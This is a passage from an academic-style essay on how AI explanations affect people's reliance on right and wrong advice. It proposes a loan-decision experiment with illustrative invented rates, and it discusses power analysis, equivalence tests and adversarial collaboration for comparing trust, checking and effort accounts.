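It is also unclear why the experts did better with mismatched photographs. Some photographs showed the bird's true species, which gave away the answer, as the account based on checking would require. Others showed a jumble of species, which may have lowered trust. Spitzer and colleagues had no group without explanations, so they can't tell whether the mismatched explanations helped or the matching ones hurt. The paper also gives contradictory results for non-experts. According to one passage, they accepted correct advice more often when the explanations were incorrect, but according to the detailed results for photographs, they accepted it less often.

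*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment that comes closer to separating the accounts. Explanations from a language model increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, whereas links to sources were associated with less reliance on wrong ones. From this, the paper concludes that making an answer easier to check has a different effect from making it look more authoritative. But links to sources may do both, so the next step is to vary how easily people can check an explanation while keeping its length and polish the same.

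### A decisive experiment

In the maze studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues varied both the bonus and the explanation, but they reported the effect of each separately, and only for wrong advice. The following design would also measure how the two interact and how people respond to right advice.

Participants decide whether a loan application meets a bank's written rules. Each file has eight pages, and the rules settle every case, so the experimenter knows the right answer. An AI says whether the application passes and gives an explanation of about 30 words. A checkable explanation might read:

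> Repayments may not exceed 35% of income. Page 3 gives a monthly income of €2,400 and page 6 gives repayments of €910, which is 38%, so the application breaks the rule.

An uncheckable explanation of the same length might read:

> The system compared the applicant's income and repayments with the bank's rules and weighed them against the rest of the file. Together, these figures indicate that the application breaks a rule.

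When the advice is wrong, the checkable explanation contains an error that anyone can see by opening the cited page. For example, page 6 might give repayments of €610 rather than the amount stated in the explanation. The uncheckable explanation reads the same whether the advice is right or wrong.

The experimenter randomly assigns 1,000 people to four groups of 250, which differ in whether the AI's explanations can be checked and whether the reward for each correct decision is low or high. Everyone learns beforehand that the AI is right about 70% of the time, which is also how accurate people are on these cases without its help. After some practice, each person decides 40 cases without feedback, and the AI is right on 28 and wrong on 12. Each case comes with right advice for some people and wrong advice for others, so that wrong advice doesn't always come with the harder cases. Participants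 can leave as soon as they finish, which gives them a reason to save time.

The experimenter uses a pilot study to set the rewards. They time how long people take to check each explanation, then choose one payment too small to make checking worth the time and another large enough. They also confirm that people who check the checkable explanations catch most of the errors, and that both kinds of explanation seem equally well written. The experimenter therefore decides what counts as checkable or effortful before seeing the main results.

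The computer records how long each explanation stays on the screen and whether the person opens the cited page. The explanations are equally long, so extra time can't come from having more to read. On ten randomly chosen files, participants rate how much they trust the recommendation before they decide, because accepting a recommendation might itself raise their trust. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that people who saw a language model's explanation both relied on the AI more and trusted it more, and suggested that they may have trusted it more because they had accepted more of its answers.

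The rates in the next table are invented. All the accounts start from the same behaviour in the group with uncheckable explanations and a low reward, so that they are easy to compare. People in this group accept half the AI's answers unread and judge the other half of the files themselves, so they follow 85% of right advice and 65% of wrong advice.

| | Uncheckable, low reward | Uncheckable, high reward | Checkable, low reward | Checkable, high reward |
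|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust: right / wrong advice followed | 85% / 65% | 77% / 53% | 89% / 72% | 82% / 61% |
| Trust: d′ / c | 0.65 / −0.71 | 0.66 / −0.41 | 0.64 / −0.90 | 0.64 / −0.60 |
| Checking: right / wrong advice followed | 85% / 65% | 85% / 65% | 92% / 25% | 92% / 25% |
| Checking: d′ / c | 0.65 / −0.71 | 0.65 / −0.71 | 2.08 / −0.37 | 2.08 / −0.37 |
| Effort and reward: right / wrong advice followed | 85% / 65% | 85% / 65% | 86% / 60% | 92% / 25% |
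| Effort and reward: d′ / c | 0.65 / −0.71 | 0.65 / −0.71 | 0.83 / −0.67 | 2.08 / −0.37 |
| Quick and careful thinking: right / wrong advice followed | 85% / 65% | 78% / 48% | 85% / 65% | 92% / 25% |
| Quick and careful thinking: d′ / c | 0.65 / −0.71 | 0.82 / −0.36 | 0.65 / −0.71 | 2.08 / −0.37 |

Under the trust account, page numbers make the AI look careful, so people follow more of its advice. A higher reward makes them more cautious. Discrimination stays the same in both cases. Trust ratings should rise with checkable explanations but stay the same when the reward increases, because the reward affects only how much trust people need before they follow the advice. Accuracy would stay between 68% and 71% in all four groups, so measuring accuracy alone would not reveal these changes.

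If the checking account is right, people will catch most errors whenever the explanation makes that possible, regardless of the size of the reward. This assumes they are willing to check, so even the low reward must be enough to motivate them. If hardly anyone in the low-reward group opened the cited page, that group's results could not show whether checking works.

The effort account predicts that checkable explanations will help much more when the reward is high. If someone who checks a file follows 95% of right advice and 5% of wrong advice, she should check one file in 12 at the low reward and two in three at the high reward. The reward should have no effect when the explanations can't be checked. According to the formula from Holstein and colleagues, people who are no more accurate than the AI never gain by working alone, so a higher reward shouldn't make them judge more than the half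 of the files they already judge themselves.

If a high reward instead makes people think carefully in general, it should have some effect even when there is nothing to check. In the table, these people judge three quarters of the files themselves and accept the rest unread. They follow less advice and discriminate slightly better, but they still get about 70% of the files right because they are only as accurate as the AI. The effort account and the careful-thinking account clearly differ only in their predictions for this group. If people in this group behave as they do at the low reward, the result supports the effort account.

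The recorded page openings provide a further test. If the effort or checking account is right, people should rarely follow wrong advice on files where they opened the cited page, and should follow it much more often where they didn't. If the difference between the groups is just as large among files where nobody opened the page, something other than checking must have caused it.

Having participants work through ten more files at the end, without any AI, would show whether they had learned the rules from the explanations. The experiment wouldn't test cognitive fit, because that would take at least two tasks and two formats, with each format predicted to work better on a different task.

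### Safeguards

Tests could use an AI about as accurate as the people it advises. When accuracy is equal, following more advice indiscriminately neither helps nor harms, so a gain in accuracy is better evidence that people can tell good advice from bad. Similarly, in the signal detection model by Berger and colleagues, a neutral cut-off is best when accuracy is equal. In the maze studies, the AI and the people were about equally accurate.

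*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) includes an experiment in which 843 people answered questions about small visual details in films, which a language model almost always got wrong. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Among those who could consult the AI, this payment scheme reduced requests for advice from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six and raised correct answers from 11% to 16%. That fits the effort account, but also a trust account in which higher stakes make people cautious. Because almost none of the advice was right, the experiment can't show whether people became better at recognising bad advice or less willing to take any.

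The test needs people and the AI to find different cases easy, as well as to be equally accurate on average. Otherwise neither can correct the other, and no explanation can make much difference. Holstein and colleagues selected ten images on which people and the AI performed similarly, ten on which the AI did better and ten on which people did better. The loan files could be selected in the same way.

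The accounts need testing on several tasks because the same kind of explanation can look useful on one and harmful on another. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* also tested rationales on separate groups of students. On logic problems, students who saw rationales agreed with 89% of the AI's right answers and corrected 48% of its wrong ones, compared with 63% and 28% for students who saw only the answer. On visual puzzles, students who saw rationales corrected only 16% of the AI's errors, the lowest rate of any group with AI help, although the differences between groups could be due to chance (p = 0.055). The AI models and rationales also differed between the tasks, so it isn't clear whether the task, the model or the rationales mattered. Repeating the loan experiment with other tasks, such as answering questions about long documents and finding routes on a map,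 would show whether its result depends on reading rules.

The study needs enough people to detect an interaction, because the effort account predicts that the effect of checkability depends on the reward. If individual d′ scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, about 220 people in total would give an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.3. For the same chance of detecting an interaction of 0.3, the study would need about 220 people in each of the four groups. The invented interaction is much larger, about 1.25, but the real one may be small.

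The used-car experiment was too small for this purpose. Its researchers calculated that 240 people were enough to detect an average effect of 3.7 percentage points on accuracy. With the same spread of individual scores, that sample could detect an interaction only if it was at least about eight points. The researchers had predicted that separate verdicts would help more when they came with rationales. The estimated difference was in that direction but only 1.6 points.

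**Equivalence tests for predicted nulls.** The checking account predicts no interaction. Failing to find one would not confirm this, because a small or noisy experiment could miss a real interaction. For an equivalence test, researchers must name in advance the largest interaction they would treat as practically zero, such as 0.3 in d′. With that limit, they can claim equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.3 and 0.3. If there is truly no interaction, about 245 people per group would give an 80% chance of showing this, so the design needs 1,000 people.

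Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted no effect in easy mazes and counted this as confirmed because the interval included zero, but the interval was far too wide to pass an equivalence test. Berger and colleagues use a much stricter standard, treating accuracy differences of up to one percentage point as practically zero. Showing that an explanation has so little effect would take roughly 4,500 people in an experiment like the one on used cars.

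In an adversarial collaboration, supporters of competing theories design an experiment together. *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (2026) notes that the largest current project of this kind, COGITATE, began partly because its theories had developed without reference to one another. Theories about AI explanations have developed in much the same way. Before collecting data, a trust theorist and an effort theorist would each have to approve the materials, write down the d′ and c they expect for each group, and name a result that would count against their own theory. They should also register these predictions publicly. Marcoccia and colleagues, for example, registered the prediction that access to AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to say "I don't know". The prediction failed in all three experiments that tested it, and they reported the failures.

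Both sides also need to agree on how to check that the explanations being compared are similar. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* compared the length, reading level and tone of its texts before interpreting the results. Its exploratory analysis suggested that more persuasive explanations made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. If an uncheckable explanation were also more persuasive, its persuasiveness could therefore produce a difference unrelated to checking.

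**Comparison of fitted models.** Different processes can produce the same average. A group might follow 25% of wrong advice because its members check two thirds of the files thoroughly, or because they read every explanation with moderate attention. Researchers could write each account as a set of equations that predicts individual choices as well as group averages. They could then fit each model to 30 of a person's decisions and compare how well the models predict the other ten, so that a flexible model doesn't score better just by fitting noise.

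Researchers should first check whether the experiment can tell the models apart by generating artificial data from each model, fitting every model to them, and seeing whether the one that generated the data fits best. *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (2026) does this for three models of how people learn categories, and repeats the test with different rates of random answers. Its system also proposes new experiments and picks the one expected to reduce uncertainty about the theories the most. In a study of AI advice, this method could show, for example, that adding a third level of reward would be more informative than recruiting another hundred participants.

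### Rivals, or steps in one process

Some of the accounts may not compete. The effort account concerns when people check, while the theory of quick and careful thinking describes what they do when they don't check. An officer might skim because reading isn't worth her time, and then take a fluent explanation as a sign of competence. In that case, quick thinking is a step in the effort account. The two conflict only where they predict different behaviour, such as whether people keep skimming when they know that a few seconds of checking would earn them a large bonus.

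Cognitive fit can be a step in the same process, because a format that suits the task makes checking easier. But under fit theory, people can also make errors while translating information from one form to another, however hard they try. In the maze studies, people followed more wrong advice with written directions than with a highlighted path. A large enough bonus should remove that difference if people hadn't bothered to trace the directions, but not if they traced them and got lost.

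Checking can also lead to learning. Someone who opens the cited page and finds an error has checked one recommendation. If she remembers that the software often misreads repayments, she has a better mental model for the next one. When a later explanation gives her nothing to check, only the learning account predicts that her experience will still help.

The trust account is harder to test against the others. An officer who checks a recommendation and finds a wrong figure on page 6 stops trusting that recommendation and rejects it. If trust means only her belief that this particular answer is right, it is the last step in nearly every account, and no experiment could count against it. To test trust against checking, defenders of the trust account have to measure trust separately from that belief, for example as willingness to rely on the system before seeing a case.

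Experimenters can test whether an effect depends on a particular step by holding that step constant. If a reward improves decisions only by making people check, its effect should disappear when everyone has to open the cited page before answering. If the effect remains, the reward must also work in some other way. Experimenters could instead measure how often people open the page and adjust for it statistically, but this evidence would be weaker because people who choose to open it may differ in other ways, such as skill.

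Deciding which accounts are rivals is partly a theoretical problem. *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* proposes that opponents in such cases agree on what would count as progress and publish only once they have achieved it. For the trust and checking accounts, progress could mean agreeing on a case in which the two predict different decisions. If the opponents can't find one, they don't yet have a disagreement that an experiment could settle.
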